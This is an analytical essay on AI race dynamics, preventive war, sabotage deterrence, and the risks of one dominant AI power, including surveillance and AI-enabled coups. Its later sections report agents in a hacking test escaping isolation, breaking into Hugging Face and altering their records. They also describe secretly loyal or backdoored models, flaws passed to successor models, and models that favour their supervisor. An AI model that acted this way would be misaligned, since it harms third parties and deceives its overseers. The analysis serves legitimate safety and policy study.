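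Fearon's condition for a preventive war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning now and later, δ is how much the follower values the next period compared with this one, and c is the follower's cost of war, measured in periods of benefits. Suppose each period is a year and the leader's chance rises only from 60 to 80 percent. If δ is 0.9 and war costs the follower 1.5 years of benefits (15 percent of the present value of all benefits at stake), the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.015, so the follower still fights.

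In this account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia was growing too strong. Russia could have promised not to use its strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once it had that strength.

Secrecy can cause wars too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's ideas to superintelligence, notes that satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are but not what algorithms they run. A state may also be unable to prove its strength without giving up the advantage behind it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't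 correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. A government with a new way into its rival's networks would have the same problem, because demonstrating it would let the rival fix the flaw.

The numerical example assumes that the shift in power is certain. If the follower holds 40 today and will keep it unless the leader pulls ahead, it gains from fighting only if it thinks the chance of the leader pulling ahead is above 37.5 percent. The example also treats the total as fixed. If AI multiplied the total by ten and the leader left the follower 5 percent, the follower would have 50, twice what it could expect from war. And against a nuclear-armed leader, the follower's losses from fighting could be far more than 40, which would make war worth less than nothing to it even this year.

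### Joining forces against the leader

Weaker states could also combine forces. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage has to hold against every plausible coalition of rival armies and AI systems. Suppose the leader has a strength of 50 and its two rivals have 30 and 20. With a decisiveness of 2, meaning that the odds of winning equal the square of the strength ratio, the leader beats the larger rival 74 percent of the time and the smaller one 86 percent of the time, but beats both together only half the time.

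AI capabilities are harder to combine. If two countries whose models are each eight months behind form an alliance, their best model is still eight months behind. They can pool chips, money and researchers, but this takes time, and each has to trust the other with its best methods. As with Davidson's blocs, some members might later dominate the rest, so the members face the commitment problem among themselves.

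The leader could try to split a coalition of rivals by offering one member a generous deal, but that member would have no more reason than the others to believe the leader's promise. The coalition's most valuable members are countries that control a bottleneck, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, because they can slow the leader down without a war.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can already threaten each other's AI projects, and that this threat could keep the peace. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to get superintelligence for itself would expect its rivals to disrupt the project with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, the bombing of its data centres. If every state expects this, none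 makes the attempt and nobody has to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of a situation that may soon exist, not as a call for attacks.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff may come about by default. It adds two steps to the escalation ladder: tampering with a rival's models and destroying its chip supply chain. It cites as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These cases are weak evidence about the United States and China, because Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

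For a follower, sabotage is a kind of preventive war that takes fewer resources. Suppose the follower keeps benefits worth 25 as long as the balance of power holds and loses them all if the leader pulls ahead. A sabotage campaign that uses resources worth 5 and has a 60 percent chance of preserving the balance has an expected value of 0.6 × 25 − 5 = 10. If the campaign could also start a war that causes the follower losses worth 100, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of that war reaches 10 percent.

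The threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if each side can see what the other is doing. A nuclear power can wait until after an attack to retaliate, because some of its weapons will survive. Under MAIM, a state has to act on suspicion, because it must stop the rival's project before it succeeds. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of starting a forbidden project in a given year, and intelligence services detect 90 percent of such projects but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About two thirds of the alarms would then be false.

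The red line is also hard to place. Governments could ban training runs above a certain size, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs. They could ban AI systems from doing AI research by themselves, but companies are already handing that work over gradually, with no clear moment of change. Each side would be tempted to test a vague line, while enforcing a strict one would require constant sabotage of ordinary commercial research.

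Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the problem of escalation. AI could make leading projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, which would leave missile strikes as the only threat. They consider this dangerously unstable, but they acknowledge that mutual deterrence has an advantage over a race because it slows both sides down.

Successful sabotage may only delay the leader. If a follower sets back a rival with an eight-month lead by three months, it is still five months behind, and the leader has a reason to retaliate. If the leader then delays the follower by three months, both are three months behind schedule and the gap is eight months again. The delay might still be useful if governments used it to negotiate or to make the systems safer.

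### Whether anyone would start a preventive war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack on the rival's data centres might not end the programme. And it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

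But they also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a preventive attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, might lead to war more easily if both governments thought they were in a race.

Katzke and Futerman take the danger more seriously. A follower might judge that it could keep an attack limited, using hacking or conventional weapons, and that the risk of escalation was smaller than the risk of permanent domination. They cite a war game about AI races in which states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players don't suffer the consequences of a real war, so the result shows that they find this reasoning persuasive but is weak evidence of how often governments would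 act on it.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a leader could avoid provoking an attack by hiding its progress, because a project of this size uses large amounts of energy and many staff and suppliers. They also see a dilemma for the leader, because weak security lets rivals keep up by stealing the research, but strong security gives them more reason to attack. Moving everything into a few guarded sites also makes an attack easier.

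### When both sides race

A follower that can't stop the leader may try to overtake it by spending less time on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the 2016 model shows that competition makes catastrophe more likely, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress raises the risk further. For example, a developer that is sure it is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety. If it learns that its lead is only one month, it has a reason to cut its safety work to less than a month. The 2016 model also suggests that extra competitors make caution harder to sustain.

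Roussel and colleagues limit states to racing or pausing. A state that races accepts a risk of losing control of its superintelligence if it wins, which they estimate at 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses accepts no such risk. They then ask how bad losing control has to be before a state would rather pause. They measure this harm, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

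Let P be the leader's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, W the share of the benefits that only the winner gets, and s the chance that a racing winner stays in control, here 0.85. The advantage of racing against a paused rival is B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the follower pauses, the leader prefers to pause when

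C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If the follower races, the leader prefers to pause when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For the follower's choices, P replaces 1 − P. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these values of C.

| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Leader pauses if follower pauses | Leader pauses even if follower races | Follower pauses if leader pauses | Follower pauses even if leader races |
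|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A larger capability gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. In the last row, racing would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 88 to 97 percent, while racing against a paused leader would raise the follower's chance from 12 to 38 percent.

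Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds":

- In *Safe Harmony*, both sides pause, and no other outcome is stable. With an 88 percent leader, this happens at C = 5.
- In *Preemption*, both race, and no other outcome is stable. With a 73 percent leader, this happens at C = 2.
- In *Trust*, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Evenly matched rivals are in this position at C = 3.
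- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races. This happens with an 88 percent leader at C = 3.

If C stays at 3, a growing lead therefore moves the two sides from Trust to Subversion. Diplomacy might be enough to keep evenly matched rivals from racing, but a follower that is far behind would need another reason to stop, such as a share of the benefits. Lowering W provides that reason. If the winner alone gets only 70 percent of the benefits, the cost at which evenly matched rivals can both pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ lowers that cost by about as much, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

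Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption as dominant when the two sides are nearly level, but their formulas give a more complicated answer. At these settings, level rivals are forced to race only if C is below 1.6, while a leader with a 79 percent chance and its follower are forced to race until C reaches 3.1. Level rivals can still fall into a race at much higher costs if they don't trust each other.

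The word "pause" is also a little misleading, because one side eventually wins even when both pause. The model therefore compares careful development with careless development and doesn't cover a permanent ban. It has one round and two players, and it leaves out sabotage and war. A real leader that paused could watch its follower and start again, which should make pausing less risky for it than the table suggests.

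### The case for racing and the case against it

Aschenbrenner's case for racing is partly a safety argument. As Rendall and colleagues report, a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to make its AI safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If two rivals are level, neither can slow down without falling behind. Roussel and colleagues quote a related argument from the American Enterprise Institute, that a country that stops alone gives its competitor the advantage.

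Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan requires too many things to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The lead may also be too short. CAISI estimates it at eight months, so spending three months on extra safety work would use up more than a third of it.

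Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Rival governments would then have a reason to attack the leading project. An AI that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Its abilities would probably have to improve very suddenly to give one country such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controlled system would put enormous power in the hands of the few people who ran it.

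According to one analysis, governments face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In the analysis's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

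The result depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks it can keep control of its AI, survive any attack and then dominate its rivals will value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman argue that nobody who accepts the premises of the race should be so confident.

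They also give an example of a careful state that still races. It thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. But it also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Evidence that lowered its estimate for China to 5 percent would reverse the decision. Good information about a rival can therefore prevent a race driven by suspicion, although in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model the same kind of information makes an existing race more dangerous.

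This argument works best against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. It has less force against a government that wants to stay somewhat ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons, which Katzke and Futerman accept it can do without racing to superintelligence. In practice, though, staying somewhat ahead and racing to superintelligence can look identical from abroad, because both involve building data centres and restricting chip exports.

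Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race between governments has begun. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which fits poorly with an all-out race. But Chinese leaders might start racing if they came to believe the Americans already were.

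### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leader that doesn't want to dominate has an interest in proving it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made this easy. It identifies two main obstacles. The gains from domination might be so large that no penalty a country could accept today would outweigh them. Intentions also change. Presidents can't promise how their successors will behave, or even be sure how they themselves would use such power.

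A gesture does little to reassure rivals if the leader gives up the same amount whatever it does later. Suppose a peaceful leader would gain 50 by avoiding a preventive war, while an aggressive leader would gain the same 50 plus a chance to dominate, worth perhaps 500. If giving up 40 would calm rivals, both leaders would do it, and the aggressive one would have more reason to, so the rivals would learn nothing about which kind of leader they faced.

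A better signal harms the leader only if it breaks its word. The United States could make public promises and lose its reputation if it broke them, or it could require Congress to approve any first strike. But a country that could overrule everyone might not care about its reputation, and voters might forgive a broken promise to a foreign rival. Patell and Guest think valuable property held by a third party is more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. To avoid that penalty, the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

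A country leading in AI would reassure its rivals most by making itself unable to dominate them. Its developers could train AI systems to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, or build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. But nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Rivals would also need proof that the systems they know about have these limits, that there are no secret systems, and that the limits will carry over when AI helps design its successors.

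Reassurance may not have to convince a rival completely to prevent a war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States will be the one to get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The overall danger is 12.5 percent. If a U.S. promise of restraint lowers only the last estimate, to 20 percent, the danger falls to 5 percent, which might not justify a war. The promise also has to last only until the rival catches up. But reassurance can backfire. For example, a new law to govern AI weapons might convince a rival that those weapons are close.

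### Negotiated limits and the talks of 2026

A leader can also make its promises easier to believe by limiting its own power. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by transferring some of its new strength to its rival, because this removes the rival's reason to attack. In the example with 100 at stake, the leader couldn't offer enough to prevent an attack if the follower's chance of winning was going to fall from 40 to 10 percent. If an agreement kept that chance at 32 percent or higher, generous terms in the first year would be enough to prevent one.

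Such an agreement would need inspection. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. This is doubtful if companies build the most dangerous systems with the same chips and methods as their commercial products. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, so limits on large data centres may work only temporarily.

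Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more cautious because more people fear a loss of control. They cite open letters by researchers, the safety summits that began in Britain in 2023, and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But public fear raises C in their model only if governments share it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

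Some of the companies now want to slow down. In 2024, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" (September 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators and that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. Evaluators could give governments better information about what the leading systems can do. If only American companies slowed down, their lead would shrink. That would make a preventive attack less likely, but supporters of racing object to giving up any of the lead.

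Later that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. Neither measure limits what anyone can build. The incident channel could still help with false alarms, because a government whose systems suddenly failed could ask its rival about the failure before assuming sabotage.

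The talks could also cover safety research, which both sides can share without trusting each other much. Rendall and colleagues note that no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some methods that make an AI system more reliable also make it more useful to an army, so governments would have to decide which methods to share.

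## What defection looks like under one dominant power

If talks fail and one power becomes able to overrule all the others, no foreign army can stop it, but people or AI systems could still break its rules or take it over. Outsiders could build dangerous AI in secret. Insiders, such as a president or the head of a national AI project, could turn the power's own AI against the rest of the government. That AI could also stop obeying anyone. A dominant power is strongest against outsiders, but the monitoring and force it uses against them would also help an insider or a disobedient AI take and keep control.

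### The vulnerable world argument

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known reason for wanting a single dominant power. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it. Governments also could not have removed all the world's glass and metal.

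Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing very serious crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means at least 15 percent of humanity dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

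He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would still succeed. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 8,000, the police could have no more than about a one in 800,000 chance of missing each attacker.

Domestic policing is not enough if some governments refuse to do it, or if states have reason to use the weapon first. Bostrom notes that decades of Cold War diplomacy brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though both sides accepted that the danger was real. A world institution could solve these problems, and in principle so could one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

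Hanson objected, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He also worried that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy. The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that the danger is already growing. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since data on bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. But Hanson's worry about policy remains, because people would live under the dominant power even if the dangerous discovery never came. Bostrom does not say whether the protection is worth living under such a power.

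### How it could stop outsiders

A dominant power could begin to control AI through chips, imposing the controls that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes for an international agreement. It would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track every new chip from the factory. Devices on the chips would check what the chips were doing. The power would also restrict research that makes training cheaper or lets people spread it over many small sites.

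The controls focus on training because training is much easier to detect than use. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, and once a dangerous model exists, anyone can copy its weights and nobody can prove they have deleted every copy. The dominant power would then have to watch even small groups of chips.

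Dominance would remove several of the obstacles that Barnett lists. States could not refuse inspection or keep chips in closed military sites, and the power would know where to look because a few factories make almost all advanced chips. But dominance would not stop the compute needed for a given capability from falling, which Barnett cites estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, then at those rates outsiders who can hide 1,000 chips could train one in about one to four years, and outsiders who can hide only 100 could do so in about two to six.

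| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 100 hidden chips are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 | 11 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The top row assumes that the dominant power has slowed research well below its historical pace. Barnett thinks this might be possible because few people can advance the frontier, and officials could track them and interview them about their work. But monitoring these people would achieve little if outsiders had AI systems able to do the research.

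As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, monitoring has to reach further. Inspectors would at first visit only large data centres, then university server rooms as well, and eventually they would need to know what people run on their home computers. Barnett expects such monitoring to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

### How far ahead it must stay

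The power also has to survive the outsiders it misses, so it must discover each danger early enough to protect people before anyone else can cause it. How large a lead this requires depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that attack and defence in computer networks could both move at the speed of AI. Defence would be slower in biology, because a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

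If the power could repair the world's software in a month, a lead of a few months over outsiders might be enough. But if it needed four years to install air filters and build vaccine plants, and outsiders could make the virus 1.7 years after the power's AI first could, everyone would be exposed for 2.3 years. Being ten times as capable would not help during those years unless it also sped up construction or improved policing.

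A power could try to keep its margin by stopping AI research everywhere, including its own laboratories. That would slow the fall in the cost of dangerous AI, but it would also stop the power from improving its defences with better AI. If the power banned research for everyone else and continued its own, its margin would grow every year. The power gap between it and the people it governs would also grow, and whoever captured it later would have more to use against them.

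### Surveillance, error and abuse

Inspecting factories and data centres is not enough when the dangerous materials are everywhere. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculated that if this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world output.

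A system that wrongly flagged just one person in a million each day would still produce about 2.9 million false alarms a year. Even if all 8,000 plotters acted in the same year and the system caught every one, only about one alarm in 370 would be genuine. Bostrom suspects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Such a policy could also create new plotters. If resentment tripled the number of plotters, the police would have to cut the share they missed to a third of its earlier level to keep the risk the same.

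Officials might also have little time to check an alarm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes twentieth-century history running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within a day would probably have been riskier. A dominant power would not have to fear retaliation if it bombed the wrong data centre, so it would have less reason to wait for better evidence.

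Bostrom acknowledges the danger of abuse. One option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, since it might take years to build and there could be only hours of warning. But a future ruler could switch it on for other purposes, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This is possible, but it depends on whoever later controls the system also using it carefully.

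### How insiders could take over

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that people who fear concentrated power have to explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the most important check on a coup is ordinary people's refusal to take part. Bostrom notes that the Soviet hardliners who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. Their coup still collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament.

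Advanced AI could make those soldiers unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe leaders who replace officials and troops with AI systems loyal only to them. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 percent. If it needs only ten people and many obedient machines, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 90 percent. A leader could do much of the replacing openly and legally by presenting each step as a way to save money or respond faster to an enemy.

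An experiment on current models gives a little evidence that AI can favour a boss without being told to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. Cutting it would raise profits, and the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. The instructions always told the model to be objective, and differed only in whether they said the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

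When profits were just below the target instead of just above it, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget. For models reporting to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. This 3.8-point difference was not statistically significant and could be chance, but the difference between the chief executive and the board and auditor combined was significant. In a follow-up with four models, a bonus for the model's own supervisor had a larger effect than one for another executive (12.2 points against 4.2). Three of the eight models in the main experiment showed no tilt toward their supervisor, and all eight were weaker than the best models of late 2026. Skewing a budget recommendation is also very far from helping with a coup. But the result suggests that a government could get partly loyal AI advisers just by deciding whom they report to.

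A coup could also start inside the project that builds the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the project's leaders could give its systems a *secret loyalty*, meaning that the systems obey those leaders while appearing to serve everyone. An army might deploy robots that passed every security test, only for the robots to turn on the government. If the same AI helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and replacing the original model would not remove it. An elected president could dismiss an official whose machines were openly loyal to that official, but wouldn't know to do so if the loyalty were secret.

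The third danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that a few people get exclusive access to abilities such as superhuman hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of them. If the head of the project secretly assigned 1 percent of a million such workers to plan a takeover, he would have 10,000 experts that no court or legislature knew about. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that the branches of a government can no longer check each other once one branch can plan and act far better than the rest.

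These routes are plausible, but each needs AI much more reliable than today's. Armed forces may also keep people in charge of weapons for many years, and plotters would have to stake their lives on a system they could not fully test. If that system were misaligned, meaning it had goals its makers did not intend, their heavy reliance on it could let it seize power for itself.

### Safeguards against insiders and their weak points

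Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Anthropic's principles for its own models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, come close to this. They list an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people, explicitly including Anthropic and its employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. Such a rule is useful against a general or a customer but weaker against the people who train the model, because they can train the refusal out again. Plotters could also divide the work into tasks that each look innocent. In a disputed election, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and the AI's choice of whom to obey could decide the outcome.

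Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. Testing a model's behaviour is unlikely to be enough. If only one phrase in a billion triggers a loyalty, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Auditors would do better with access to the training data and a record of every change to the model, but the leader of a secret national project could refuse access or choose the auditors himself.

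Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to share their best systems with several groups, so that a legislature, for example, has AI advisers as capable as the president's. This makes it harder to keep dangerous AI away from outsiders, since every additional user could misuse it or let someone steal it. A developer could reduce these risks by letting the groups use the system without giving them its weights, but could then cut off their access during a coup.

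Governments could buy military AI from several independent suppliers. If each of three suppliers has a 5 percent chance of building in a secret loyalty, the chance that all three do is about 0.01 percent, compared with 5 percent if a single supplier provides the whole army. But the chance that at least one does rises to 14 percent, so the safeguard works only if the loyal two thirds of the army would quickly fight the disloyal third.

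These measures would often restrain the same people who would have to adopt them, so they are easier to adopt before anyone has much to lose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that reaching agreements to share power is one of the problems people cannot leave to a later superintelligence, because such agreements are feasible only before the intelligence explosion begins.

### When the AI itself defects

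A dominant power might run its ministries, factories and armed forces on one AI system, or on several that share the same training. They would then all share any flaw in that system or training. Some of this concentration already exists in business. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a failure in one of these services could affect many companies at once. Today a company can switch to another supplier or go back to doing the work by hand, but neither would be possible in a world with only one system and no trained staff.

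The power could assign some copies of its AI to watch the others, but copies may fail together. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents a set of hacking tests to do in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, so the break-in happened even though the copies did not all behave alike. As an independent company, Hugging Face could report the attack, but there might be no such outsider if one power ran everything.

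A misaligned system could also make its flaw permanent by passing it on to its successors, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" their development. Suppose each new generation has a 2 percent chance of acquiring a serious hidden flaw. If people find and remove any flaw before the next generation, the chance that the current system is flawed stays at 2 percent. If every generation passes its flaws on, that chance rises to 33 percent after 20 generations. Human researchers who have left the work to AI for that long may no longer know how to check it.

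A good argument for unipolarity is that a power without rivals doesn't have to hurry, so it could spend years testing a system before relying on it. If careful development carries a 5 percent risk of misalignment and hurried development 10 percent, one careful project is half as likely to fail as any one of its hurried competitors would have been. But if the single system were misaligned, everyone would be affected, and no other AI of similar strength could oppose it. The case for unipolarity is therefore strongest if the dominant power would use the extra time and testing would find the flaws.

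### When a ruler or a set of values cannot be replaced

An AI that obeys perfectly can still make a mistake permanent if the mistake is in its instructions. In the past, a ruler's mistakes could end when the ruler died, lost a war, ran out of money or faced a revolt by his own guards. A dominant power has no foreign enemy that could defeat it, and AI guards don't revolt unless they are misaligned. Even the ruler's death might change little if the AI kept enforcing his wishes.

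If a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, it has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. If AI reduces the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the regime has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The yearly chances are invented, and nobody knows how stable such a regime would be. Internal quarrels might break it up, as Davidson feared for an economic coalition.

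Even a well-meaning government could lock in moral mistakes. If it used AI to enforce the moral views of 2030 on everyone, it might also stop people from discovering what was wrong with them. A majority in 1800 with that power would have locked in many laws that almost everyone now rejects. Bostrom argues that a world government could similarly prevent the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

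### Whether a benign leader could enforce limits and do nothing else

Some people hope that a benign leader would use its advantage only to stop others from building dangerous AI or weapons. Bostrom's argument requires only this kind of limited power. It supports suppressing acts that nearly everyone condemns and settling disputes that could devastate civilisation, but not controlling trade, religion or ordinary politics.

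How narrow enforcement can stay depends on what people need to build a dangerous technology. As long as it takes 100,000 chips, the leader could inspect data centres and leave most people undisturbed. Once it takes only a few chips or ordinary laboratory equipment, preventing it requires monitoring private life and deciding which research and conversations count as dangerous. A government could end up doing this even if it sincerely intended only to inspect data centres.

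Leaders also change. Suppose the first is benign, but each successor has a 5 percent chance of wanting to hold power forever. The chance that at least one of the first ten successors wants this is about 40 percent. Since a single success could be permanent, what would stop a bad successor matters more than the first leader's good intentions.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes ways to divide power over AI that could help here, including oversight bodies that can demand evidence, a right for humans to override AI in high-stakes decisions, and expiry dates on any authority given to AI. It also calls for public, private and open-source development to continue side by side, so that no one developer controls everything. A power that bans independent development to stop outsiders would have to give up much of this check. Expiry dates may also come too late, because if progress runs ten times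 as fast as usual, a five-year grant of authority covers 50 years' worth of change.

All the legal checks need somebody to enforce them. If the police are AI systems that obey only the president, he can ignore a court's order to stop. The order binds him only if those systems obey the court, or if someone else controls something he needs. Patell and Guest's proposal to keep a country's chips abroad, where the host could seize them, is a check of the second kind. It would reassure rivals before the country became dominant, but a country that could already overrule the host could take the chips back. A country therefore has to accept real restraints before it becomes dominant, or divide control internally so that no single office can use all of its strength.

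### A national project or a joint one

One way to divide control is for several countries to build and run the leading AI together. A national project is simpler, can act quickly, and has fewer sites and staff for spies to target. But the restraints on it are only as strong as one country's constitution, and foreigners, who have no vote there, would have to trust it.

Suppose that over some period, each of five countries has an independent 10 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to misuse the AI. A project run by one of these countries then has a 10 percent chance of capture. If all five run a joint project and any three must approve major uses, the chance that would-be abusers control at least three votes is about 0.9 percent. Requiring all five to approve would make misuse even less likely. But if each member also had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing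 in a real emergency, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one blocked the response.

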